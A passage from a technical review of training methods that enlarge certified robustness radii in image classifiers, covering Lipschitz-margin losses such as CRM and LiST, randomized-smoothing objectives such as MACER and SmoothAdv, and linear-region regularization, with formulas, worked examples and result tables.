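where z_y is the true class's logit, t is a positive constant and the sum runs over the K − 1 rival classes. (K is the number of classes from here on.) The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most K − 1 times as large. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

m_t ≤ logit margin ≤ m_t + log(K − 1)/t.

For example, let the true logit be 3 and the two rival logits 2 and 1, so the margin is 1. The soft margin is 0.687 at t = 1 and 0.999 at t = 5. With two rivals, the soft margin can be at most 0.693 below the margin at t = 1 and 0.139 below it at t = 5.

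Fazlyab and colleagues also show how ordinary cross-entropy fits into this picture. Minus the cross-entropy is

z_y − log Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum now includes the true class. The extra term makes the sum larger and the whole expression smaller, so minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the soft margin at t = 1. In the example it is −0.408, below the soft margin of 0.687. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore raises a lower bound on the logit margin, but not necessarily the radius.

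The bound is loose for confident predictions, since minus the cross-entropy can never exceed zero, however large the margin. The exact relation is

cross-entropy = log(1 + exp(−m₁)),

where m₁ is the soft margin at t = 1. Cross-entropy is thus itself a decreasing, strictly convex function of the soft margin. Its weight is 1/(1 + exp(m₁)), which is one half at m₁ = 0 and less than 0.01 at m₁ = 5.

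For the radius, CRM uses the refined Lipschitz certificate from the first section, which is the smallest ratio of a logit difference to its own Lipschitz bound Lᵢ. Log-sum-exp smooths this minimum in the same way:

r_t = −(1/t) · log Σ exp(−t·(z_y − zᵢ)/Lᵢ).

The gap is again at most log(K − 1)/t, but here it is a distance. CRM used t = 5 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and t = 12 for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Both settings allow a gap of up to 0.44, about three times the radius of 36/255 (0.141) at which Fazlyab and colleagues evaluated the networks. The soft radius can therefore be negative for an input that has a valid certificate. They certified the trained networks with the exact minimum, so the reported radii are sound, but training maximizes only a rough approximation of them.

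### A tighter Lipschitz bound

CRM also replaces the usual product of layer constants with a tighter bound, which follows from writing ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. Take a network that computes W₁·ReLU(W₀x). On the linear half, the two weight matrices act as the single matrix W₁W₀. The other half stretches distances by at most one half. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

½·‖W₁W₀‖ + ½·‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖,

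where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value. The result is never larger than the usual ‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖, because ‖W₁W₀‖ cannot exceed that product.

Suppose W₀ doubles the first feature and halves the second, while W₁ does the reverse. The usual bound is 2 × 2 = 4, the new bound is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the true constant is 1. The method extends the argument to deeper networks layer by layer. On networks trained with CRM to classify handwritten digits, the usual bound on the constant for a pair of classes averaged 266 and the new one averaged 64, so a typical certified radius was about four times larger.

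### How CRM performed

CRM warms up with a few epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary training, then adds λ·g(r_t) for the correctly classified inputs. Without the warm-up, networks trained poorly or not at all, probably in part because an untrained network classifies few inputs correctly and so has few radii to enlarge.

For comparison, Fazlyab and colleagues used published results for GloRo, which uses the usual product bound, and for a method that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, which trains with a local Lipschitz constant for each input. Many ReLU units may never switch on in a small region, and a local bound can leave them out.

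| Dataset and l2 radius | Method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1.58 | GloRo | 92.9% | 50.1% |
| | Local Lipschitz | 96.3% | 55.8% |
| | CRM | 96.3% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| | Local Lipschitz | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| | CRM | 74.8% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | GloRo | 35.5% | 22.4% |
| | Local Lipschitz | 36.9% | 23.4% |
| | CRM | 24.0% | 18.0% |

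The local-Lipschitz figures on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet come from the method's best version, which replaces ReLU with MaxMin, a unit that sorts pairs of values. The best version without MaxMin certified only 54.3% on CIFAR-10, less than GloRo, so the local bound alone does not explain the result.

CRM had the highest certified accuracy of the three on the first two datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 5.4 percentage points below the best and its ordinary accuracy was 13 points lower, although Fazlyab and colleagues describe the result as on par with the best methods. They used a cruder bound for the last layer because 200 classes give 19,900 pairs of logits, and this bound may have contributed to the lower accuracy.

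### The shape of g mattered less than expected

Fazlyab and colleagues started from the argument that g should be strictly convex, but they measured no significant improvement from strict convexity. They settled on the linear function −r_t, with a cutoff r₀ beyond which an input has no influence. This function has the same slope as a hinge with γ = r₀.

The cutoff may explain why convexity made little difference. On CIFAR-10, r₀ was 0.2, so only radii between 0 and 0.2 had weight. Over that range, an exponential weight with α = 5 falls only from 1 to 0.37, so most of the preference for small radii comes from excluding the large ones.

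The position of the cutoff did matter. On CIFAR-10, raising r₀ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 66.8% and certified accuracy at radius 0.141 from 64.2% to 61.0%. Lowering r₀ from 0.2 to 0.15 raised accuracy to 75.7% but reduced certified accuracy to 63.5%. The best cutoff was thus somewhat above the radius of interest, and rewarding much larger radii reduced both accuracies. These comparisons used one random seed, so differences of less than a point mean little.

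The Lipschitz bound made a larger difference. When Fazlyab and colleagues trained with the product bound, certified accuracy fell from 64.2% to 54.7% and accuracy from 74.8% to 62.3%. A loose bound makes the radius look smaller than it is, so training restricts the network more than necessary.

The value of λ had the largest effect. The CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of zero at λ = 5 and 64.2% at λ = 15, but its accuracy under attack was slightly higher at λ = 5 (73.6%, compared with 72.3%). The attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, but the comparison suggests that the extra regularization mainly made the network easier to certify.

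### Rewarding the margin without a limit

Some networks are built to have a fixed Lipschitz constant. When that constant is 1 for the l2 norm, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, so rewarding the margin also rewards the radius. Singla and colleagues argued in 2022 that cross-entropy does too little to increase the margin in such networks, so they subtracted a multiple of max(margin, 0) from the cross-entropy loss. In terms of the template, they used g(r) = −r with a mask.

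*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two faults in this reward. Its gradient is discontinuous, jumping from zero to its full value when an input becomes correctly classified. It can also dominate the rest of the loss, because cross-entropy gives an input less weight as its margin grows, while the linear reward gives it the same weight at any margin. Confidently classified inputs can then determine the direction of training.

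Lai and colleagues also argue that a Lipschitz-constrained network may lack the capacity to give every input a large margin. The constraint limits how well the network can fit its training data, and they prove that lower capacity raises a lower bound on the average margin loss. Their loss aims to increase the margin of most inputs, but puts less emphasis on doing so as training on those inputs proceeds.

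Limited capacity also weakens the case for −log r. If the network cannot be made robust on some inputs, −log r still gives those inputs the largest weights, and training may shrink the radius on many other inputs for a small gain on these.

### Why a hinge failed for l-infinity-distance networks

An l-infinity-distance network replaces the usual weighted sum in each neuron with a distance,

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

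where w and b are learned. Moving x by some l-infinity distance changes each output by at most the same amount, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in that norm. Its certified l-infinity radius is half the logit margin.

The original training method, from 2021, minimized the hinge loss max(θ − margin, 0). Certifying a radius of ε requires a margin above 2ε, which is 16/255 for the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. The method set θ at 80/255, five times as high. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that only 1.62% of the training images had margins above θ after training. After 4,000 epochs, the share was still below 2.5%.

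Because almost every image is below the threshold θ, the hinge behaves like the linear function, and training maximizes the average margin regardless of the radius of interest. Lowering θ to 6ε or less did not solve this problem, because it reduced certified accuracy even on the training images.

The cause was an approximation used during training. The l-infinity distance depends only on the feature with the largest difference, so most weights receive no gradient. Training therefore starts with an l_p distance, to which every feature contributes, and raises p from 8 to 1,000. An l_p layer with d inputs can stretch l-infinity distances by a factor of up to d^(1/p). For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, these factors multiply to about 568 at p = 8.

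At this stage, a margin above θ is a poor indicator of the radius, because the true divisor may be hundreds of times larger than the assumed one. The hinge therefore stops rewarding an image that is still close to the boundary. As p rises, the Lipschitz constant falls and the margins collapse, but by then the gradients are too sparse to restore them.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the loss with

λ · cross-entropy(s·z) + min(max(1 − margin/θ, 0), 1),

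where z is the vector of logits and s is a learned scale that the network itself lacks. Cross-entropy keeps increasing the margin without a fixed threshold, which helps while the Lipschitz constant is large. As p grows, λ decays towards zero and the second term, a clipped hinge, takes over.

Clipping caps the penalty at 1, so misclassified images contribute no gradient through this term. The certified radius r is half the margin, or zero for a misclassified image, so the clipped hinge equals (2/θ)·max(θ/2 − r, 0), which is the hinge from the table above with γ = θ/2. The 2021 loss penalized misclassified images in proportion to how wrong they were, including images that had little chance of becoming robust.

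With the same architecture, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 56.80% to 54.30%. At 16/255, certified accuracy rose from 19.28% to 29.04%. The loss isn't the only difference, because the new method also dropped some tricks from the original. But its training curves support the explanation. The share of training images above the threshold no longer collapsed, and the best θ for training images moved from about 6ε to nearly 2ε.

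A threshold on the margin therefore works only when the Lipschitz constant is known and stable. CRM avoids this problem by dividing the margin by the current Lipschitz bound before applying the cutoff.

### How the Lipschitz constant changes the loss

For a network with a fixed l2 Lipschitz constant L, even plain cross-entropy is a function of the certified radius. With two classes, the margin is √2·L·r, so cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(−√2·L·r)) for a correctly classified input. Up to a common factor, its weight is

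1 / (1 + exp(√2·L·r)).

The constant L works much like α in the exponential. An input on the boundary has a weight of 0.5. At a radius of 36/255, the weight is 0.45 if L = 1, 0.31 if L = 4 and 0.001 if L = 35. A small L spreads the weight almost evenly, as −r does, while a large L concentrates it on inputs that are misclassified or close to the boundary.

Some recent methods also subtract an offset ξ from the true class's logit before computing cross-entropy. In the two-class case, the weight then stays above one half until the margin exceeds ξ, so the offset acts as a smooth version of the hinge's threshold.

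LiST (Chiron et al., 2026) chooses L during training by measuring calibration. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A standard correction divides a trained network's logits by a temperature T fitted on held-out data. If T is above 1, the network was overconfident.

Since rescaling the logits cannot change the certified radius, LiST applies the correction to the Lipschitz constraint instead and lets further training adapt to it. After each epoch, it fits T on a held-out tenth of the training data and sets

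new L = old L / T.

LiST tightens the constraint if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another. Once L has been stable for 30 epochs, LiST freezes it and trains for another 100 epochs with the held-out data included.

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at l2 radius 36/255 | Calibration error |
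|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 23.0% |
| Fixed L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 13.5% |
| Fixed L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 3.2% |
| Fixed L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 1.6% |
| Fixed L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| LiST, ξ = 0 | 86.6% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| LiST, ξ = 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% | 1.2% |

With fixed constants, increasing L from 4 to 128 raises accuracy by about ten points but removes nearly all the certified accuracy, as expected. At L = 1, the network is so constrained that it makes too many mistakes, and certified accuracy also falls.

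Without an offset, LiST settled at L = 34.7. With an offset of 3, its certified accuracy was one point higher and its accuracy one point lower than those of the network with L fixed at 4. The clear gains are better calibration and no need to search for L. CRM had already reached 64.2% at the same radius in 2023 with a different architecture.

The certified accuracy of 34.5% without an offset is uncertain. In a separate set of experiments, Chiron and colleagues report 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting and final L. This 8.7-point difference is several times larger than the 1.8-point variation across the three runs behind the 34.5% figure.

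Calibration does not yield the constant that gives the largest certified regions, as Chiron and colleagues acknowledge. When they cut the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 images to 10,000, LiST produced a constant of 15.7 instead of 34.7. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.4%, but certified accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.6%.

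## How does training for randomized smoothing maximise the radius?

At a fixed noise level σ, training can enlarge the region that randomized smoothing certifies only by changing how the base classifier classifies noisy copies of the input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet falls sharply if the base network is trained only on clean images.

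Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by adding noise to the training images, usually with the same σ as in certification. This is called Gaussian training, and its loss is

average over δ of −log F_y(x + δ),

where δ is the noise and F_y is the probability that the network's softmax output gives the true class. The radius does not appear in the loss. Most later methods either add a term for it or change the point at which the network sees the noise.

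### From the certified error to a loss

MACER, short for "maximizing the certified radius", puts the radius into the loss. Zhai and colleagues start from the certified error at a target radius ε, which counts an input as an error unless the classifier labels it correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. An input can fail in two ways, but never in both at once:

certified error = [misclassified] + [correct, but radius below ε],

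where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent cannot minimize these counts, because they stay constant under most small changes to the network and then jump. Zhai and colleagues replace each count with a surrogate loss, which has to be an upper bound on the count, differentiable and numerically stable.

For the first count they use cross-entropy. A misclassified input gives its true class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least log 2. With the usual natural logarithm this is 0.69 instead of 1, so cross-entropy is an upper bound only up to a constant factor. For the second count they use a hinge on the radius r of each correctly classified input:

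λ · max(ε + ε̃ − r, 0),

where ε̃ is a small positive constant. If r is below ε, the maximum exceeds ε̃, so the loss exceeds 1 whenever λ is at least 1/ε̃.

The second condition rules out a radius computed from votes. If 13 of 16 noisy copies vote for the true class, a small change to the weights usually leaves the count at 13, and the gradient is zero. MACER therefore uses soft smoothing, which averages the softmax probabilities of the noisy copies instead of their votes. For logits u₁ to u_K, the probability of class c is

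z_c = exp(β·u_c) / Σ exp(β·u_j),

where β is called the inverse temperature. A larger β pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, so the average approaches the share of votes. With two classes whose logits differ by 0.1, the higher class gets a probability of 0.52 at β = 1 and 0.83 at β = 16.

Soft smoothing has a certificate of its own, with the same formula as before. If z̄ is the average over the noise,

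r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(z̄ of the true class) − Φ⁻¹(z̄ of the runner-up)).

The proof extends a lemma that Salman, Yang and colleagues proved in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). For any function with values between 0 and 1, applying Φ⁻¹ to its Gaussian average gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Moving the input by a distance d therefore lowers the first term and raises any rival class's term by at most d/σ each, so they cannot become equal before d reaches r. Zhai and colleagues use the soft version only in training. When they certified the same networks with both the soft version and vote counting, vote counting consistently gave larger radii.

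Numerical stability is a problem because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as the probability approaches 0 or 1. The slope is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, about 38 at 0.99 and about 300 at 0.999. The hinge solves this by excluding inputs whose radius is already large. Let ξ be the difference in brackets in the formula for r, so that r = σξ/2. The hinge is active only while ξ is below γ = 2(ε + ε̃)/σ, and MACER sets γ directly, usually to 8. Since the two probabilities add up to at most 1, the true class's probability is below 0.99997 whenever the hinge is active with γ = 8. The slope at 0.99997 is about 7,500.

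With γ = 8, the hinge's threshold is a radius of 4σ, just above the sampling limit of about 3.8σ, so the hinge gives equal weight to correctly classified inputs throughout the certifiable range. In practice it works much like the linear function −r of the previous section.

### The algorithm on one input

Each training iteration has six steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Make k noisy copies of each image.
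3. Run the network on the copies and average their softmax probabilities.
4. Select the images whose true class has the highest average.
5. For each selected image, find the runner-up class and compute ξ.
6. Take one gradient step on the batch average of −log z̄_y, plus (λσ/2)·max(γ − ξ, 0) for the selected images.

Suppose that σ = 0.25, λ = 12 and γ = 8, and that an image has three possible classes and two noisy copies. The network gives the true class and its two rivals probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 on the first copy, and 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08 on the second. The averages are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The image is classified correctly, so both terms apply:

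- ξ = Φ⁻¹(0.80) − Φ⁻¹(0.15) = 0.842 + 1.036 = 1.878, which is a soft radius of 0.235
- classification loss = −log 0.80 = 0.223
- robustness loss = (12 × 0.25/2) × (8 − 1.878) = 9.183

The total is 9.406. If training changes the averages to 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the soft radius grows to 0.345 and the total falls to 7.969. About 92% of that fall comes from the robustness term.

An image that is barely misclassified has no robustness loss, but one that is barely classified correctly has a robustness loss of 12. Masking causes this jump, as described in the previous section, although here the jump is finite. With the same λ and γ at σ = 1.0, it would be 48. At that noise level, Zhai and colleagues started training with λ = 0 and switched to λ = 12 only after lowering the learning rate.

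MACER's classification term also differs from the Gaussian training loss because it averages the true class's probability over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm. One misclassified copy therefore adds less to the loss, which suits a classifier that predicts by majority vote. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.99 on nine noisy copies and 0.01 on a tenth. The Gaussian training loss is 0.47, almost all of it from the tenth copy, while MACER's classification loss is 0.11.

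### MACER's original results

Zhai and colleagues trained the same networks as Cohen and colleagues, a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They used 16 noisy copies of each image on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. They mainly compared their method with SmoothAdv, the adversarial training method of Salman and colleagues, using the published SmoothAdv model with the largest average certified radius at each noise level. The CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.25 follow, with training times on one P100 graphics processor.

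| Method | Accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 | Average radius | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 75% | 60% | 43% | 26% | 0.416 | 1.3 |
| SmoothAdv | 74% | 67% | 57% | 47% | 0.538 | 82.9 |
| MACER | 81% | 71% | 59% | 43% | 0.556 | 61.6 |

MACER certified more inputs at small radii, and SmoothAdv certified more at the largest radius. The differences were larger at σ = 0.5, where MACER's accuracy was 66% and SmoothAdv's was 50%, but at a radius of 1.75 MACER certified 12% of inputs and SmoothAdv 23%. Their average certified radii were close, at 0.726 for MACER and 0.709 for SmoothAdv.

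On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, MACER reached an average certified radius of 0.544 after 117.9 hours of training on four processors, and SmoothAdv reached 0.528 after 193.1 hours. At σ = 1.0 the averages were almost equal (1.008 for MACER and 1.003 for SmoothAdv), but the curves of certified accuracy against radius crossed again. MACER had higher accuracy (48% against 40%), while SmoothAdv certified more images at radius 3.0 (20% against 14%).

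The claim that MACER has the larger average radius in every setting was not confirmed on CIFAR-10. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, found that the published figures came from 500 consecutive test images. On all 10,000 test images, the released MACER model had an average radius of 0.531 at σ = 0.25, compared with 0.544 for SmoothAdv. The best SmoothAdv models also had larger average radii at σ = 0.5 (0.717 versus 0.691) and σ = 1.0 (0.785 versus 0.744).

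Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, retrained MACER with the published settings and obtained 0.518 on 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25. On ImageNet they obtained 0.438 at σ = 0.25 and 0.634 at σ = 1.0, both much lower than the original results, and they do not explain the difference.

MACER's speed advantage depends on how SmoothAdv is set up. The 82.9-hour SmoothAdv run used ten attack steps per batch. When Liu and colleagues used two steps, SmoothAdv took 15.5 hours at σ = 0.25 and MACER took 32.8, because it ran for 440 passes through the data instead of 150. Zhai and colleagues also tried a 150-pass version of MACER, which took 21 hours and had an average radius of 0.531 on their test images.

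### What the settings do

Increasing λ improves robustness at large radii but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, increasing λ from 0 to 16 raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 32% to 46% and lowered accuracy from 82% to 78%. The average certified radius was highest at λ = 12.

With λ = 0, which removes the radius term, MACER still reached 0.488, so about half of the full method's gain over Gaussian training (0.416) came from the extra noisy copies, the different classification loss and the longer training. The radius term mattered far more at σ = 0.5, where Gaussian training scored 0.491, MACER without the term 0.515 and the full method 0.726.

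With a low γ, training stops rewarding a larger radius too early. At σ = 0.25, γ = 2 puts the threshold at a radius of 0.25. The average radius was then 0.455, lower than with no radius term. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 67%, compared with 71% at γ = 8, so the lower threshold did not help even at that radius. Raising γ from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy from 81% to 75% and left certified accuracy at radius 0.75 almost unchanged. As with CRM, the best threshold was above the radius of interest.

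More noisy copies of each input give a better estimate of the radius and its gradient. Going from one copy to 16 raised the average radius from 0.448 to 0.556 at σ = 0.25, and from 0.306 to 0.712 at σ = 0.5. Two copies came closer to the 16-copy result at the lower noise level (0.519) than at the higher one (0.589).

The inverse temperature β had less influence. At σ = 0.25, every β from 2 to 32 gave an average radius between 0.534 and 0.556, while β = 1 and β = 64 gave about 0.515. If these runs used the same 500 images, a certified accuracy near one half has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the smaller differences are not reliable.

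### SmoothAdv

SmoothAdv trains on noisy copies of an adversarial example instead of the original image. For each image x, an attack looks for the point x̂ within an l2 distance ε that maximizes

−log (average over δ of F_y(x̂ + δ)).

The network then takes an ordinary Gaussian training step on noisy copies of x̂. The attack targets the soft smoothed classifier by searching for points where the average probability of the true class is low. Cohen and colleagues had earlier suggested taking the logarithm before averaging, but found such attacks ineffective.

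The example with ten noisy copies suggests why. Lowering the tenth copy's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 0.46 to the average of the logarithms but reduces the average probability by only 0.001. An attack on the wrong objective can therefore focus on further lowering the probability of copies that are already misclassified.

Salman and colleagues also found that standard adversarial training of the base classifier, without smoothing in the attack, led to noticeably smaller certificates. They certified the finished classifier with the usual sampling procedure.

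With the best model chosen for each radius, SmoothAdv certified 73% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, compared with 61% for Gaussian training. The figures were 38% and 22% at 1.0, and 16% and 4% at 2.25. Pre-training on other images and adding unlabelled ones raised SmoothAdv's figure at 0.25 to 81%, but had almost no effect from 1.0 upwards. The main drawback is the extra computation, since an attack with ten steps and eight noisy copies needs 80 forward and backward passes per image before each weight update.

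### Consistency regularization

Jeong and Shin object to soft smoothing, which both earlier methods rely on. If the base network gives the true class 0.4 and the runner-up 0.3 on every noisy copy, the true class wins every vote, so the certified radius is as large as sampling allows. Yet the soft radius at σ = 0.25 is only 0.034. A method that maximizes the soft radius therefore pushes the network towards high confidence that the certificate does not require.

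They instead penalize disagreement between noisy copies. If F̂(x) is the average output over the noise, the loss is the average over δ of

CE(F(x + δ), y) + λ · CE(F(x + δ), F̂(x)),

where CE(a, b) is the cross-entropy of the prediction a with b as the target. If the output is the same for all noise, the vote is unanimous and the radius is maximal, whatever the class.

The second term is the entropy of the average output plus the mean divergence of the noisy outputs from that average. For the three-class image above, these are 0.613 and 0.036. The penalty therefore also rewards confidence, though less directly than MACER does. When Jeong and Shin removed the entropy and used a large λ, predictions often became too close to uniform.

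Consistency regularization needs only two noisy copies of each image, so training takes little compute. In one comparison at σ = 0.5, it took 8.7 hours, compared with 4.6 for Gaussian training, 14.1 for MACER and 23.1 for SmoothAdv. But the penalty doesn't depend on the true label. With λ = 40 on handwritten digits, some classifiers had the maximal radius on every input while their accuracy fell to chance.

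### SmoothMix, CAT-RS and AdvMacer

*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) examines the points around an input. Two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, so a nearby point with a large radius for the wrong class limits the input's own radius. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the highest average probability of a wrong class was 24.2% on clean test images and 78.5% on adversarial images found within a distance of 4.0. Smoothed classifiers are often more confident about these adversarial images than about the originals.

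SmoothMix runs an attack with no explicit limit on distance to find a point x̃. It then draws a fraction t between 0 and ½ and trains on noisy copies of

(1 − t)·x + t·x̃, with the target (1 − t)·F̂(x) + t·(uniform distribution).

For ten classes and F̂_y(x) = 0.8, the target for the true class halfway to x̃ is 0.45. The full loss is the Gaussian training loss plus η times this mixing loss. An optional variant replaces the original image in the first term with the image produced by the first attack step, which adds some of the effect of SmoothAdv without extra computation.

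The gains are largest at large radii. At σ = 1.0, the strongest version certified 22.4% of handwritten digits at radius 2.75, compared with 12.1% for SmoothAdv and 5.8% for Gaussian training. Its accuracy was lower, at 93.3%, compared with 95.8% for SmoothAdv and 96.3% for Gaussian training.

CAT-RS, introduced in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), accounts for how confident the smoothed classifier is on each training image. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it had higher certified accuracy than SmoothMix at every radius, and its advantage over earlier methods was clearest at σ = 1.0. The proposed explanation is that confidence varies more between images when the task is harder, so treating them differently helps more. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted with Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 73.4% for SmoothMix and 72.6% for MACER.

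AdvMacer finds an adversarial example x̂ with SmoothAdv's attack, then applies both terms of MACER's loss at x̂ instead of x. If x̂ is correctly classified with a soft radius r̂ and lies at distance d from x, the Lipschitz argument above implies that the soft radius at x is at least r̂ − d. The method therefore maximizes a lower bound on the soft radius at x.

On 500 CIFAR-10 images, Liu and colleagues report average radii of 0.554, 0.742 and 0.794 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.541, 0.735 and 0.758 for SmoothAdv with equal training time. Accuracy was also about two points higher at each level. The first two gains in radius are small for a test on 500 images, since moving from 500 images to the full test set changed MACER's average by 0.025. Testing both methods on the same images removes some of the uncertainty.

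### Where each method gains and loses

The next table compares methods on the full CIFAR-10 test set at σ = 0.5. The last two rows come from Jeong and colleagues, and the others come from Jeong and Shin, who used the same network and certification procedure.

| Method | Accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.75 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 3.9% | 0.525 |
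| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 12.6% | 0.691 |
| SmoothAdv, fixed settings | 64.4% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 14.0% | 0.689 |
| SmoothAdv, best of published models | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 24.0% | 0.717 |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 16.1% | 0.725 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 21.0% | 0.737 |
| SmoothMix | 65.0% | 49.2% | 34.5% | 18.1% | 0.715 |
| SmoothMix with one-step variant | 61.8% | 49.5% | 37.2% | 19.8% | 0.737 |

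At radii of 1.0 and 1.75, every other method certifies far more images than Gaussian training. Among the later methods, the settings matter about as much as the objective. The two SmoothAdv rows differ by 11 points in accuracy and 10 points at radius 1.75. Both gaps are larger than the gap between MACER and SmoothAdv with fixed settings in any column. Consistency with λ = 10 and SmoothMix without the one-step variant both come within a point of the best accuracy and have average radii above 0.7.

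At σ = 0.25 the differences are smaller. MACER had the highest accuracy (79.5%) and the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.25 (69.0%), but certified only 40.6% at 0.75. SmoothAdv certified 47.5% at 0.75 and had an accuracy of 73.4%. Consistency regularization and SmoothMix fell between these two methods on both accuracy and certified accuracy at 0.75. An engineer who needs a particular radius should therefore compare methods at that radius. Sun and colleagues re-evaluated several of these methods in 2025 and questioned the use of average radius as a metric, which a later section discusses.

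### Training for smoothing in 2025 and 2026

The objectives above date from 2019 to 2023 and are still the standard reference points. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists Gaussian training, SmoothAdv, MACER and consistency regularization as the main ways to train a base classifier. It studies an alternative in which a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, cleans each noisy copy before it is classified, so the classifier itself needs less resistance to noise.

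Another line of work trains the noise level. A single σ must work both for inputs near the decision boundary, which need little noise, and for inputs far from it, which could have large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains a second network to estimate a suitable noise variance for each input and fine-tunes the classifier to match. In the more compute-intensive of its two reported settings, training the estimator took 63 hours on eight processors, and fine-tuning the classifier took 0.7 hours on the same number. Jeong and colleagues argued in 2021 that noise levels that vary with the input would eventually suffer from the curse of dimensionality, so the certificate for such a method needs particular care.

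Other recent methods reduce the computation needed for certification or tighten the certificate. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 processor-hours. To avoid this, it trains a surrogate network to predict the smoothed class probabilities, then uses a one-time statistical calibration to turn the predictions into radii that hold with high probability. Delattre and colleagues derive a larger certified radius by also using the Lipschitz constant of the base classifier. Training with noise tends to keep this constant small near the data.

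## How do linear-region and bound-propagation objectives enlarge the region?

The first three objectives in this section use the network's weights, whereas randomized smoothing needs only its outputs on noisy inputs. Each objective computes a region around a training input where the network provably keeps its prediction, and rewards a larger distance from the input to the region's edge. The resulting certificates hold with certainty. Most of the experiments use the l-infinity norm.

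### Maximum-margin regularization

A ReLU network is linear on each set of inputs that produce the same on/off pattern in its hidden units. Each such set is a polytope with at most one face per hidden unit. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) train networks to keep these faces and the decision boundary far from the data.

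Inside the polytope, the value entering hidden unit j is a linear function of the input, vⱼ·x + aⱼ, and the unit's face lies where this value is zero. The distance from the input to the nearest face is

d_B = min over j of |vⱼ·x + aⱼ| / ‖vⱼ‖,

where ‖vⱼ‖ is the dual norm, as in the Lipschitz certificates of the first section. The logits are also linear inside the polytope. If z_y − z_s is the true class's lead over a rival class s, and g_s is the gradient of that lead, the distance to the decision boundary is

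d_D = min over s of (z_y − z_s) / ‖g_s‖.

Outside the polytope, the network follows a different linear function, so d_D may be wrong if the decision boundary lies there. For a correctly classified input, d_D is the exact robust radius when d_D ≤ d_B. When d_B is smaller, it is a certified radius because no decision boundary lies within that distance of the input.

Suppose the margin near the input is x₁ + 9x₂ + b, as in the running example, so d_D is 0.18 in the l-infinity norm. Suppose also that the nearest face belongs to a hidden unit that receives 3x₁ − x₂ + c, which equals 0.4 at the input. This face is 0.4/(3 + 1) = 0.1 away, so the certified radius is 0.1. If training raises the unit's value to 1.0, the face moves to a distance of 0.25 and the certified radius becomes 0.18, which is exact.

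Maximum-margin regularization (MMR) adds λ times the following penalty to the cross-entropy:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

Both terms are hinges, with thresholds γ_B and γ_D. With both thresholds at 0.2, the penalty in the example falls from 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 to 0.1 when the face moves. For a misclassified input, d_D is negative, so the second term still has a gradient that pushes the input towards the correct side, which MACER's masked hinge lacks.

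Croce and colleagues average each hinge over several of the nearest faces or decision hyperplanes, and use fewer of them as training proceeds. Averaging moves more hyperplanes in each step and speeds up training.

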